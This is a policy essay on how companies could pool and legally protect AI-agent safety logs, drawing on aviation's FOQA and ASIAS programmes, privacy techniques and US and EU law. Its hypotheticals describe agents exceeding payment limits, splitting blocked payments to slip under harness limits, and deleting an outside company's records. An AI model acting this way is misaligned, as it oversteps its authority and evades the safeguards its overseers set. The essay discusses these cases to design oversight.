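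Seven days would often be too short a time to keep the link between an agent's session and the people involved. A supplier may complain after a month that a payment never arrived, and by then nobody could identify the user to ask what happened. Companies could set the period for each kind of task based on how long mistakes take to be discovered.

### Why text is harder to clean than flight data

In an airline's records, the flight number is in a known field, so software can delete it without interpreting the rest of the record. In an AI agent's log, a name can appear in the request, a file path, an email signature, a code comment or a screenshot. Companies can use software to mask such details, but the software has to recognise them first.

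Even very good software will miss some identifying details. Suppose it catches 99% of them and a long session contains 200. It will miss two on average. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

Masking every name still wouldn't be enough to hide identities. An invoice line that reads "second instalment for restoring the cathedral organ, $11,940" contains no name, but few companies restore cathedral organs, and a web search would probably find the right one.

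Language models have made this kind of re-identification easier. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published interviews in which scientists and other professionals described how they use AI. Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee. Scientists are easier to find than most people because they publish what they work on, but businesses also publish a lot about themselves online.

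Heavier masking would destroy what the analysts need. If software blanks out every sum of money, nobody can see that the agent tried to pay $12,000 when its limit was $10,000. The solution for the weather works here too: the company can extract the safety facts first and delete the text afterwards. The record of the forbidden payment would then contain only:

- type of action: payment
- over the agent's limit: yes, by 20%
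- human approval: none
- blocked by the harness: yes
- attempts in the same run: one

None of this identifies the supplier. But analysts can't use deleted text to answer new questions. To check later whether agents split large bills to stay under their limits, an analyst would need amounts and invoice numbers that the pool doesn't have. Companies could keep the full logs for a limited time and run new rules over them. Airlines do something similar when they keep samples of full-flight data with the identities removed, an option the European forum describes.

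### What the technical methods cost

The simplest method is for each company to run the agreed rules on its own logs and send the data holder only the counts, so no prompts or files leave the company. But the data holder then can't investigate an odd case or check a count against the log behind it, and every company has to rerun its analysis whenever a rule changes. The holder also can't join a developer's record of a session to the deploying business's record of the same session, so it loses the benefit that Fusion provides in aviation.

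Counting also finds only patterns that somebody has already defined. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to look for patterns that nobody has defined. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see these descriptions rather than the conversations. A similar system for agent logs might identify "agents that split a blocked payment into smaller ones" even if nobody had written a rule for it.

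The minimum group size protects individuals, but it also hides rare events, which are the main reason to pool data. Before the Lexington crash, probably no single airline had more than one wrong-runway event on record. If every airline had dropped groups smaller than 20 before sending its data, all these events would have been lost. The data holder should therefore apply the minimum to the combined data, so companies must send it their small groups in some protected form.

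Minimum group sizes also come with no mathematical guarantee. Someone who already knows 19 of the 20 people in a group may be able to work out the twentieth. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to each published figure. The noise must be large enough that leaving out any one person's data would barely change the chances of any particular result:

chance of a result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without it

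The reverse must also hold. Epsilon (ε) is a number that the data holder chooses, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy and more noise. For a simple count, the usual method has this average error:

average error = most events that one person can add ÷ ε

Suppose a pool records 1,000 forbidden payments in a month, no user can account for more than five of them, and epsilon is 1. The published figure will be off by five on average, or 0.5%, which hardly matters. But each release weakens privacy, and 12 monthly figures add up to an epsilon of 12 for the year. To keep the year's total at 1, the holder must use an epsilon of one-twelfth each month, which raises the average error to 60, or 6%. An error of that size could hide a small improvement and would obscure a count of 15 rare events.

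Liu, Cohen, Ghazi and colleagues (2025) applied differential privacy to chatbot conversations in *Urania*. Their system groups the conversations and picks out keywords for each group, adding noise at both steps. A model then writes each group's description from the keywords, not the conversations. The system did better in a privacy test than a comparison system modelled on Clio. It is again likely to miss rare events, because a word that appears in only a few conversations is unlikely to become a keyword.

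Secure joint computation lets companies add up their figures without showing them to anyone. Suppose a company has 300 events. It splits the number into two random-looking pieces, such as 8,412 and −8,112, and sends them to computers run by two different organisations. Each computer adds up the pieces it receives from all the companies. Adding the two sums gives the true total, but neither organisation sees any company's count. The computers can also test whether a combined count reaches a minimum before revealing it, so that small groups can be pooled safely. The method works well for sums but is slow for complicated analysis, and the companies' counts are exposed if the two organisations compare their pieces. It also doesn't detect false numbers entered by a company.

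### When only four companies share a total

Secure computation hides each company's numbers, but the companies still see the total. When only a few companies contribute, the total can reveal a lot about each one's numbers.

Suppose four developers record 600, 300, 80 and 20 events, and the data holder publishes only the total of 1,000. The second developer can subtract its own 300 and learn that the first recorded at most 700, which is within 17 percent of the true count. If the second and third developers share their counts with each other, they can subtract 380 and lower that limit to 620, an error of about 3 percent. Anyone who knows a little about the market can estimate the count even more closely.

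Changes in membership reveal more. If the total rises from 980 to 1,000 in the month the fourth developer joins, and the others' counts stay the same, anyone can work out that the newcomer had 20 events.

ASIAS had 45 commercial carriers in 2020, and in a pool that large, a member learns much less by subtracting its own count from the total. Suppose those carriers recorded 1,000 events, including 120 at the largest carrier and 100 at the second largest. The second largest could work out only that the largest had at most 900, which is 7.5 times the actual number. A narrow query can still draw on very few carriers, though. If one airline flies nearly all the aircraft of a certain type at a certain airport, a count for that type and airport is effectively that airline's count.

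Differential privacy can't hide the first developer's whole contribution to the pool of four and keep the total useful. Hiding whether one user took part requires only enough noise to mask that user's five events, but hiding the developer's contribution requires enough to mask at least 600. With an epsilon of 1, the average error would then be at least 600 on a total of 1,000.

Statistical agencies have long had to publish totals for industries with only a few firms, and some of their remedies would help here, such as requiring a minimum number of contributors. A minimum of five would block the total in this example, but it isn't enough by itself. If the fourth developer's 20 events came from two companies with ten each, the pool would have the required five members, and the second developer could still do the same subtraction.

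A dominance rule also depends on the size of each contribution. In one version, the holder adds up what everyone except the two largest contributors reported, and withholds the overall total if that sum is less than a set percentage of the largest contribution. Here the two smallest developers have 100 events between them, about 17% of the largest contribution of 600, so with the limit at 20% the holder would withhold the total. The invented airline pool passes because the airlines outside the top two have 780 events between them, or 650% of the largest contribution. But if two developers keep most of the market, the rule may block nearly every figure indefinitely.

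The holder could also publish a rate without the volumes behind it. Suppose the four developers' harnesses checked 445,000 calls, which gives about 2.25 events per 1,000 calls. The second developer can't subtract its 300 events from a rate. But if it made 100,000 of those calls and can estimate from usage figures that its rivals made about 345,000, it can multiply the rate by the combined number of calls to recover the total of 1,000 events. Rounding the rate to "about 2" would make the estimate less exact but would also hide small changes.

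Collecting data from deploying businesses instead of developers would produce a much larger pool, perhaps with hundreds of members. But if most of them used the same model, a count from 200 businesses could still be a count for one developer. The holder would have to apply its minimum and its dominance rule to both businesses and developers.

With only four developers, the data holder should probably keep the counts private and describe its findings in words. For example, it could warn that agents sometimes split a large payment to stay under a limit. All four developers could act on that warning without learning how often agents did this at any one company.

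## Protecting contributors in law

A data holder can decide not to publish four developers' counts, but it can't ignore a court order. AVweb listed three fears that airlines and pilots had about their data when FOQA was new. The FAA might punish them for what the data showed. The public might obtain the data under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. And lawyers might use the data in lawsuits. US law now protects airlines well against FAA punishment and FOIA requests, but poorly against the use of their data in lawsuits.

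### Punishment by the regulator

The FAA's promise not to punish airlines for what FOQA data reveal is in section 13.401 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 14 CFR 13.401. It covers any operator of aircraft, not just airlines, as long as the FAA has approved its programme. To get approval, the operator files a plan that sets out:

- which flight data it will collect and how it will analyse them
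- how it will correct the safety problems that the data reveal
- how it will give the FAA aggregate data
- how it will tell the FAA about each correction

An airline can run a FOQA programme without FAA approval. It then doesn't have to give the FAA any data, but it gets no legal protection either. An airline with an approved programme must submit aggregate data, which the FAA estimated would take about an hour a month to prepare because the airline already produces the figures.

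In return, the FAA will not use the data in an enforcement action against the operator or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The rule defines three terms but does not define "deliberate".

The promise limits what the FAA can use as evidence, but the agency can still inspect airlines and punish violations. Suppose the monthly figures show that an airline's fast descents at one airport have doubled. The FAA can't fine the airline based on those figures, but it can send inspectors to watch the airline's approaches there and take action over any violation they see. The agency said it expected to use the aggregate data to decide where to send inspectors.

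The airline decides first whether a problem needs correcting, because only the airline can see the individual flights. If the FAA disagrees and can't persuade the airline, it can withdraw its approval of the programme. It can also withdraw approval for wilful misconduct, or if the airline keeps violating the rules after a warning. Data the airline collects after the withdrawal are not protected.

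### The dispute over the FAA's first proposal

The FAA originally offered less protection. Under its July 2000 proposal, the agency would have given up using FOQA data for "punitive" enforcement, meaning a fine or a suspension for a fixed period, but not for "remedial" enforcement, such as revoking an operator's certificate or stopping it from flying an unsafe aircraft.

The FAA argued that it couldn't promise in advance to ignore evidence that an operator was unfit to fly. The law also required it to issue at least a compliance order when it found continuing violations. Officials at other agencies worried that any limit on enforcement would weaken deterrence. But the FAA thought it would rarely need the enforcement power it wanted to keep, and nothing in its demonstration project would have led to remedial enforcement.

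The agency received six written comments, one of them a joint submission from airline and pilot groups, and most objected strongly to the distinction. The objection is understandable, since a pilot who loses a licence indefinitely is worse off than one who loses it for 30 days, even if only the 30-day suspension counts as "punitive". Airlines and pilots' associations said they would stop taking part unless the FAA put full protection into a regulation. A law Congress passed in April 2000 also supported their position, because it required the agency to propose protection with an exception only for criminal or deliberate acts.

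The FAA gave way in October 2001 and dropped the distinction, but insisted that only approved programmes would get protection. It also kept the requirement to submit aggregate data. Some commenters had argued that this data would be useless because airlines define events differently. The agency replied that it had a statistical method to account for the differences, but didn't describe it.

The FAA probably made a good bargain. It gave up a kind of evidence it had never needed and kept the right to carry out its own inspections. A regulator without inspectors would give up much more by making the same promise.

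### Release to the public

FOIA created a different problem, because newspapers could request data that airlines had given the FAA. In 1996 Congress let the agency withhold safety information that companies provide voluntarily (49 U.S.C. 40123). The FAA implemented this in 14 CFR Part 193, which it explained in *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001).

Part 193 protects information only after the FAA issues an order designating it as protected. The FAA must first find that companies would provide the information voluntarily, that it concerns safety or security, that releasing it would discourage them from providing more, that it helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with safety. Part 193 can't cover information that a company submits to comply with a regulation, because that submission isn't voluntary.

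FAA Order 8000.81 protects flight data. The agency issued it in 2003 and updated it in *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022). The order covers nine kinds of information, including data from individual aircraft, one airline's aggregate data, the airline's identity and the corrections it has made. The FAA acknowledged in the order that airlines were still very reluctant to share data, partly because they feared that someone at the agency would release it anyway, and proposed to win their trust one step at a time.

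The protection has exceptions. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations section *Will the FAA ever disclose information that is designated as protected*, the FAA may publish de-identified summaries to explain why it wants to change a rule, and may disclose information to correct a continuing danger or for a criminal investigation. Part 193 also protects only information submitted through the voluntary programme. If the FAA learns from both an airline's protected report and an air traffic controller that an aircraft strayed into restricted airspace, it must protect only the airline's report.

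The FAA received 34 comments on Part 193, some of them from newspapers and press freedom groups. Some commenters said the rule would let the industry hide safety problems, and others wanted the agency to make reporting compulsory. The FAA answered that companies required to report tend to report only what the rule requires. Congress had argued that the public would lose nothing because it already had no access to this information. That argument was reasonable for flight data, which airlines had refused to let leave their premises, but it would be weaker for information that companies would have published anyway or that Congress could easily have required them to disclose.

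In 2012 Congress added a more direct protection, 49 U.S.C. 44735. It names FOQA and ASAP data and reports prepared under ASIAS, so the FAA doesn't have to make findings before withholding them from the public. In 2024 Congress extended the protection to information that companies submit for their safety management systems, even if a regulation requires them to have one.

Section 44735 doesn't protect de-identified information, which the U.S. Code defines as information from which everything likely to reveal who submitted it has been removed. With 45 carriers in the pool, a chart of unstable approaches by month probably identifies nobody, so the FAA couldn't use section 44735 to withhold it. A total from four AI developers might well identify one of them, so under the same wording it would remain secret.

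The older statute, the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, has no such exception and applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so the FAA can probably still withhold a de-identified chart if its Part 193 order covers the chart. In 2024 Congress extended the statute to any "third party" that receives information from the FAA, and told the agency to review and update Part 193 within 180 days. As worded, the extension doesn't cover a data holder that receives data directly from airlines, so that holder's duty of secrecy has to come from its contracts.

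### Use in lawsuits

Airlines also feared that FOQA data would expose them to more claims for damages. The FAA said in 2000 that it had no power to resolve this, and that its rule wouldn't stop a court from ordering an airline to release data.

The leading court decision came out of the 2006 crash at Lexington, which also led FAA analysts to search for earlier wrong-runway events. Families of the 49 people who died sued the airline, Comair. In US lawsuits, discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other before trial. The families' lawyers wanted reports that Comair employees had filed under ASAP, hoping to show that lax safety practices had contributed to the crash, according to AIN (2008).

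Comair argued that federal law kept the reports confidential, but a magistrate judge ordered the airline to hand them over, and Judge Karl Forester upheld the order in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006* (2008). The rules Comair relied on limit what the FAA may disclose, but they don't give an airline a privilege, a legal right to keep evidence from a court. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains that federal courts in Colorado and New York had already reached the same conclusion. The Lexington court also limited who could see the reports, so handing them to the families' lawyers didn't release them to the public.

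Comair had two decisions to rely on, both of which predated Part 193. Marcus (1997) decided one of them, *In re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, in which the defendants had claimed a privilege for some of their documents. Forester found that neither decision helped Comair.

The FAA, Southwest Airlines and a pilots' union all filed briefs against disclosure, according to Insurance Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008). John Prater, the president of the Air Line Pilots Association, said the ruling "has the potential of destroying the program nationwide". Forester was unimpressed, writing that Comair's argument "brings to mind cymbals banging together very loudly", according to Claims Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008).

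So far the judge looks right, because the programme plainly survived. Comair handed over the reports in March 2008, and twelve years later ASIAS had access to half a million written reports. But nobody knows how many reports employees didn't file, or worded more carefully, because of the ruling.

Cockpit voice recordings have more protection than ASAP reports because Congress covered them in a separate statute. A court may order an airline or investigators to release one only if the judge has listened to it and decided that the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial. A court still ordered the release of the recording from Colgan Air Flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo in 2009. The federal investigation had already finished, and the court noted that such a recording is often the only neutral evidence in a crash case. The judge also restricted distribution of the recording to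 protect the crew's families and avoid prejudicing the jury (Holland & Knight, 2010).

These are trial court decisions, which other judges don't have to follow. Still, an airline sued after a crash should assume that the other side will see any safety record relevant to the crash, usually under an order not to share it.

### How European law differs

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 covers reports of safety occurrences rather than routine flight data. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed kinds of occurrence within 72 hours, and can report other concerns voluntarily. Because much of the reporting is compulsory, the EU protects people so that they will report honestly, whereas the FAA offers protection in exchange for data.

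Authorities and companies may use the reports only to maintain or improve safety, not to assign blame or liability. A member state must not bring proceedings over an unintended breach of the law that it learned about only from a report, though national criminal law takes precedence over this rule. The regulation also stops employers from punishing staff for what they report. In the United States, protection from employers comes mainly from agreements between airlines and unions, since section 13.401 restricts only the FAA.

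Europe's exceptions are broader than the American ones. A European employee loses protection for wilful misconduct or for ignoring an obvious risk in a way that shows a profound failure of professional care. Under section 13.401 of the American regulations, a reckless pilot who didn't intend to break a rule might still be protected.

Like the US rules, the regulation offers its weakest protection in court. It directs aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance justice against the need for safety reports, so what courts may see can differ between countries.

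### What protects agent data now

No US federal law does for agent telemetry what section 13.401 and section 44735 do for flight data. SAFE, the draft reporting scheme, can't fill the gap either, because it has no legal protection to offer. Several general laws would help with some records:

| Law | What it covers | Punishment by a regulator | Release to the public | Use in lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
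| Freedom of Information Act, exemption for business information | Confidential business information given to a federal agency | No protection | The agency may withhold it | No protection |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Signs of cyberattacks, and defences against them | Regulators may not use it against otherwise lawful activities | Exempt | Nobody can sue over the sharing itself, but victims can sue over the harm |
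| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Security information about vital services, given voluntarily to the Department of Homeland Security | Authorities may not use it directly in civil cases without the company's consent | Exempt | Other parties face the same limit |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Serious incidents that developers of the most advanced models must report to the state | No protection | Exempt from the state's public records law | No protection |
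| EU AI Act (2024) | Serious incidents that companies must report to authorities | No general protection | Authorities must keep business secrets | No protection |

The exemption for business information is the easiest to get. In 2021 a court let the FAA withhold safety analyses that Boeing had given it. Boeing had kept the analyses private and submitted them under an assurance of privacy, according to the Department of Justice's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2021). An AI company would have a good chance of similar treatment for its event counts. But the exemption applies only to requests for an agency's records, so it wouldn't stop the agency from acting on the counts or a court from ordering their release.

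The two federal sharing laws go further but cover the wrong records. If an agent broke into an outside company's server, the log of its commands could count as a sign of a cyberattack, but a log of the supplier-payment agent trying to exceed its limit almost certainly couldn't. The 2002 law is the closest of the five to what a pool would need, but it covers only information about the security of services such as power or banking, and only if the company gives that information to the government.

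The 2015 Act is also unreliable because it expires. Congress enacted it for ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November, but only until the end of January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has renewed it since, it does not protect anything companies share now, though it still protects what they shared while it was in force.

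California and the EU keep incident reports confidential, but they require the reports in order to enforce the law. The AI Act offers one limited protection, to companies that test a system in a "regulatory sandbox", a trial supervised by an authority. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaching the Act, but it remains liable to anyone its system harms.

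European courts may also get more access to AI records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. An individual with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an agent's logs.

Companies can also protect pooled data with contracts that forbid the data holder to disclose what it receives and forbid the companies to try to identify contributors. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so it wouldn't bind a judge or a state attorney general.

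### Terms for a protective statute

A statute for agent data could borrow much of its wording from aviation. The hardest part would be deciding which authorities to bind. Section 13.401 works because the FAA is the regulator US airlines mainly fear. An AI company could face the Federal Trade Commission, 50 state attorneys general, and the regulators of whatever industry its agents work in. A promise from one of them not to use the data against the company would offer little protection if the others still could, so Congress would have to bind them all.

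The statute should protect the copy of the data that a company sends to an approved holder, along with the holder's analyses. Each company would file a plan listing the fields and counts it will send, as an airline does. Without this list, companies would be tempted to send extra data to get it protected. When the FAA wrote Order 8000.81, a commenter asked it to protect other data that airlines might mix in with their FOQA data. The FAA refused because an airline could then protect any information by including it in a submission.

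The statute would also need to exclude some acts from protection. The FAA's exclusion for "criminal or deliberate acts" fits agents poorly, because an agent may knowingly take a forbidden action that nobody at the company wanted. If that counted as deliberate, the statute would not protect the events the pool exists to study. The exclusion should therefore depend on what people at the company knew and did. Suppose a manager sees that an agent has attempted 300 forbidden payments in a month and removes the payment limit because the warnings are annoying. She may not have intended harm, so the FAA's wording might not exclude her action from protection. The European standard, which also covers disregard of an obvious risk, probably would.

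In return for protection, companies would have to do as airlines do: submit aggregate data, correct the problems they find and report the corrections. They should also have to keep their original logs for a set period and notify any outsiders their agents harm. Airlines don't need a separate duty to notify because a crash is obvious to the people it harms, but a business whose records have vanished may not know that someone else's agent deleted them.

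A regulator should be allowed to investigate a problem it notices in the pooled data, provided that it gathers its own evidence. The FAA can gather evidence by sending inspectors. No US agency routinely inspects AI agents at work, so Congress would have to give one the staff and the legal power to examine a company's original logs. Without them, an agency that promised not to use the pooled data as evidence would be almost unable to enforce the law.

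An expiry date would make Congress check whether the bargain was working. Ten years would be long enough to build a pool of data and see results. But companies won't contribute data if a prosecutor may be able to use it once the statute expires, so anything they share while it is in force should stay protected afterwards, as under the 2015 Act.

The statute doesn't need to block lawsuits. US airlines have contributed data for almost two decades without a privilege protecting them from disclosure in court, so AI companies may not need one either. AI companies may worry more than airlines did, since courts have decided few cases about who pays when an agent causes harm, and the first victims to obtain pooled data could shape the law. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the test for cockpit recordings, under which the judge would examine the pooled data privately and order disclosure only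 if the party seeking them couldn't get a fair trial without them.

### Would protection shield wrongdoing?

The main objection to a protective statute is that it would keep regulators and victims from using the pooled evidence when a company's agents harm people who never agreed to deal with them. Unlike pilots, who share the danger with their passengers, an AI company's staff usually aren't exposed to the harm that its agents cause to strangers.

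Lawyers who represent crash victims also complain about secrecy. They argue in *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* that important facts often first come out in discovery, even though federal investigators hold a public inquiry. The lawyers have an interest in discovery, but if they are right about crashes, discovery would matter even more for AI agents, which have no standing body of investigators like the one for aviation accidents.

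Supporters of protection can reply that the law can protect the pooled copy without protecting the underlying facts. A court could still demand the company's own logs. Similarly, aviation law protects an airline's report of an airspace violation but not the controller's. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital's analysis for a safety organisation is privileged, but a patient's medical record isn't, even if the hospital sends the organisation a copy.

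Suppose a retailer's agent logs in to a small wholesaler's ordering system to change an order, and deletes a year of the wholesaler's records. If the wholesaler sues, its lawyer would want evidence showing what the agent did, whether the retailer knew that its agents did this sort of thing, and whether the retailer was more careless than other companies.

The session log shows what the agent did. It belongs to the retailer, which created it for its own purposes, so protecting the copy in the pool does not deprive the wholesaler of evidence. This argument is stronger here than it would have been in the Lexington case, because an agent's log exists whether or not anyone shares it. Employees write ASAP reports because they trust the programme, and there may be no other record of what they saw.

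But the wholesaler's right to demand the original log is useless if the retailer no longer has it. If AI companies deleted their detailed records as quickly as most of the early FOQA airlines did, the wholesaler might not discover its loss until the log was gone. US courts require a company to keep evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but the retailer may not know that anything went wrong. The statute could require companies to keep logs of a few risky actions, such as payments, deletions and changes to outside systems, for perhaps two years. Customers would lose some privacy as a result.

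It is harder to establish whether the retailer knew. Suppose its analysts had counted 40 similar deletions over the previous six months. That count should be open to discovery if they made it for the retailer's own managers, but the retailer could claim protection if they made it only for the pool. Companies with good lawyers would soon claim that they made every embarrassing count for the pool. Hospitals and patients have fought over similar distinctions for years. In 2017 Florida's highest court held that hospitals couldn't use the 2005 Act to withhold incident reports that state law required them to keep. A statute for agents could avoid some of these disputes by keeping any count a company uses in running its own business open to discovery, even if the company also sends it to the pool.

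Only the pooled data could show whether the retailer was more careless than other companies. If its agents made unapproved deletions at five times the typical rate, the wholesaler's lawyer would want to tell the jury. Protection would keep that comparison out of court unless the judge found that a fair trial required it, so the reply fails on this point. The loss is smaller than it looks, because the comparison wouldn't exist if companies refused to join. But it is a real loss if Congress could have made them report the same figures publicly.

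The reply also needs to limit what companies can do with warnings from the pool. Suppose the data holder had told every member in March that agents were deleting records on outside systems, and the retailer did nothing before its agent wiped the wholesaler's files in June. The wholesaler should be able to prove that the retailer received the warning. The warning identifies no contributor, so using it in court would expose nobody's data. Some companies might hesitate to join a pool that could put them on notice, but airlines never got warnings without an obligation to read them.

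## Choosing who holds the data and who may see it

Whoever holds the pooled data could seriously harm the contributors. An airline could use it to learn where its rivals are weak, and a regulator could use it to look for violations. The founders of ASIAS therefore divided the responsibilities. The MITRE Corporation keeps the data, a board of industry and government representatives decides what MITRE may do with it, and the FAA provides the funding.

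### Why MITRE holds the data

MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. One of them, the Center for Advanced Aviation System Development, works for the FAA. It is a federally funded research and development centre, meaning a private organisation runs it under a long contract with a government sponsor. In 2007, the FAA chose MITRE to develop and run ASIAS. When the agency renewed the centre's contract for nine years, MITRE (2022) described the centre as "free from organizational conflicts of interest".

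That is MITRE's description of itself, but airlines have good reason to care about it. An aircraft manufacturer with access to the pool could check how often pilots mishandle a competitor's aircraft. A company that sells flight analysis software could use recordings from its rivals' customers to improve its own product. The FAA has no commercial motive, but it can fine airlines.

Each participant signs a memorandum of understanding with MITRE that covers how MITRE collects, stores, uses and passes on the data. According to ASIAS, an airline still owns the data it submits, and other participants can't open that data directly. In a 2013 audit of ASIAS, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General described MITRE's duties as keeping the data confidential, calculating the combined figures and using the data only for information sharing that the governing board directs. MITRE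 therefore couldn't sell an insurer a ranking of airlines by risk, or publish its own research on the data without asking.

These agreements don't make MITRE independent of the FAA, which funds ASIAS. If a senior FAA official demanded one airline's records, MITRE would have to refuse its own sponsor. Its best argument would be that airlines take part voluntarily, so the others might stop sharing their records if the FAA got what it demanded.

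The bargain appears to have held, at least for the first ten years. *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), an article by the business aviation trade association NBAA, reported no known security breach, no enforcement case arising from the data and no airline that had left over security or privacy. The association had a reason to present the program favorably, since it was encouraging its members to join, and a breach could have gone unnoticed. The other two claims are more convincing because an enforcement case or an airline's departure would have been hard to hide from the other members.

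MITRE's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* describes the FAA's plan to modernise and migrate the system, with MITRE taking on a new role. In the 2025 *Testimony Of FAA Before The U.S. House Of Representatives*, FAA officials Baker, Mcintosh and Heibeck said that the agency had sped up its purchase of a commercial replacement and that more than 30 million flight records had moved to a cloud platform. They did not say who would control access to the platform.

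Who controls access to the data matters more than who owns the computers that store it. If a cloud company stores encrypted records that only MITRE can decrypt, the airlines have lost very little. If FAA staff can decrypt them too, the airlines no longer have a neutral holder, even if the agreements say they do.

### Who decides what MITRE may do

For most of its history, ASIAS answered to an Executive Board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. One of the board's chairs came from industry, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *New CAST Charter* (2011) reports that Paul Morell had recently taken that post. The board assigned studies to teams, approved every analysis and sent the findings to CAST or another safety team.

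The approval rule protected contributors even from well-meant requests. An FAA manager who wanted to know which airlines flew the worst approaches into Newark needed the board's approval before MITRE could run the query, and a pilots' union or an airline could object before anyone saw the results.

In June 2024 the government and industry set up a joint body, according to the FAA's *National Aviation Safety Plan* (2025). The FAA's documents call it the Aviation Safety Team, and ASIAS now calls it the United States Aerospace Safety Team (USAST). It brought ASIAS together with the existing safety teams for airlines, helicopters and general aviation (everything from private planes to business jets). The Drone Safety Team has since joined them, as members heard at a March 2026 meeting (Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team*).

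The old arrangement had one board for the data and several separate teams to decide how to act on the findings, which was awkward when a danger involved more than one kind of aircraft. Around New York, for example, airliners using LaGuardia, Newark and JFK often cross the paths of business jets from Teterboro and helicopters from Manhattan. CAST assembled nearly 100 experts to design a better arrangement. According to USAST, they recommended improving the governance of ASIAS and putting all the teams under one national framework. USAST also wanted to shorten the time between spotting a hazard and dealing with it.

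The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) describes the team as having evolved from the Executive Board. It has two chairs, one from industry and one FAA employee selected by the agency's head. Its members include airlines, crews, manufacturers and air traffic services. Under ASIAS, the team is responsible for protecting contributors' trust and deliberating over each analysis.

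The regulator therefore didn't take control of the data in 2024. But the body that guards the data now also directs the work of reducing risks, which gives it more reason to share findings widely. That could be good for safety, since a board whose only job is to protect data can fulfill it by refusing every request. The change also requires airlines to trust more people, including representatives of sectors that contribute much less data than airlines do.

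USAST also has a large say in what the public learns. Under the 2025 proposal, information about a possible hazard generally stays confidential until the team validates it and approves its release. The FAA has since issued an order protecting this kind of information, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026).

### Who sees what

The table shows who can see what in ASIAS. The details about the FAA's staff come from the 2013 audit. A second audit in 2021 found that inspectors still lacked access to the national trends.

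| Who | Can see | Can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | Its own data, within its agreement with its pilots; its own figures beside the combined figures for similar airlines; study results | Any other airline's data |
| Data holder (MITRE) | De-identified records from all contributors | Which crew flew a flight |
| Governing board | Proposed analyses and their results | Individual contributors' records |
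| FAA headquarters | Combined figures and study results, for the few staff with approved accounts | Individual airlines' records in the pool |
| FAA inspectors | Public databases; safety measures from CAST; anything that their own airline chooses to show them | National trends from the confidential data |
| Public | Public databases; safety measures and findings approved for release | Everything else |

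Airlines get a great deal back from the data pool. The FAA helps govern the system and receives combined figures, but its inspectors may not use the confidential data in their day-to-day oversight of airlines. It would therefore be wrong to call this "regulator-only access", as if airlines handed their data to the FAA and nobody else saw them.

Even headquarters had only about 70 accounts for the confidential part of ASIAS in 2013. Most belonged to people working with CAST, the Executive Board or the management of ASIAS. The headquarters office that was supposed to identify national safety trends and turn them into instructions for inspectors had no direct access. Its officials told the auditors that they couldn't do their job properly without the data. The ASIAS office replied that the data were confidential.

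The restriction applies to the pool, but an airline with an approved FOQA programme also sends the FAA its own aggregate data separately. The FAA might therefore know that one airline's fast descents had doubled, but the inspector assigned to that airline could not find out whether they had doubled at other airlines too. The airline's safety manager could look up that comparison on the ASIAS website.

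The limits on inspectors' access have a few exceptions. Some airlines let their inspectors look at their voluntary safety data. Inspectors can join studies that concern their airlines if they accept strict rules on what they may disclose. They can also attend InfoShare, a closed meeting held twice a year for more than 500 airline safety professionals. In 2013, however, the FAA didn't require inspectors to attend or give copies of the slides to those who did.

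### What the auditors found

Congress ordered the first audit after the 2009 Colgan Air crash and asked whether inspectors could access the data. The auditors surveyed all 893 inspectors and analysts who dealt with large airlines at 26 randomly selected FAA offices. Of the 475 who replied, 292 knew something about ASIAS, and 216 of those (74 percent) thought that access to national trends from flight data and employee reports would improve oversight.

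The 74 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds. The 216 make up 45 percent of those who replied and under a quarter of those who received the survey. People who cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer. Most importantly, inspectors were predicting the value of something almost none of them had used, and people rarely turn down more information.

They did have a specific use for it, though. Inspectors score the risks at their airline with a software tool and use the scores to decide what to inspect. National trends would help them set those scores, particularly when the airline entered a new market or airport and had little experience there. If other airlines had trouble with a type of aircraft, inspectors at an airline that flew the same type could look for that trouble before it appeared at their own airline.

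The National Transportation Safety Board made a similar argument after investigating the Colgan crash. Colgan had no fully working FOQA programme, and the board thought the airline might have benefited from what other airlines knew about the same aircraft. This mostly supports sharing findings with airlines, but the board's officials also said that flight data would help the FAA follow industry trends and send its staff where the risks were.

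Inspectors were free to use the public data in ASIAS, but 78 percent of those who knew about the system didn't use that data to oversee airlines. Some said they could find the same information in other FAA databases, one of which was easier to use. This doesn't show that they would ignore the confidential trends, which weren't available anywhere else. But an inspector who has never seen a useful result from a system may not look for one.

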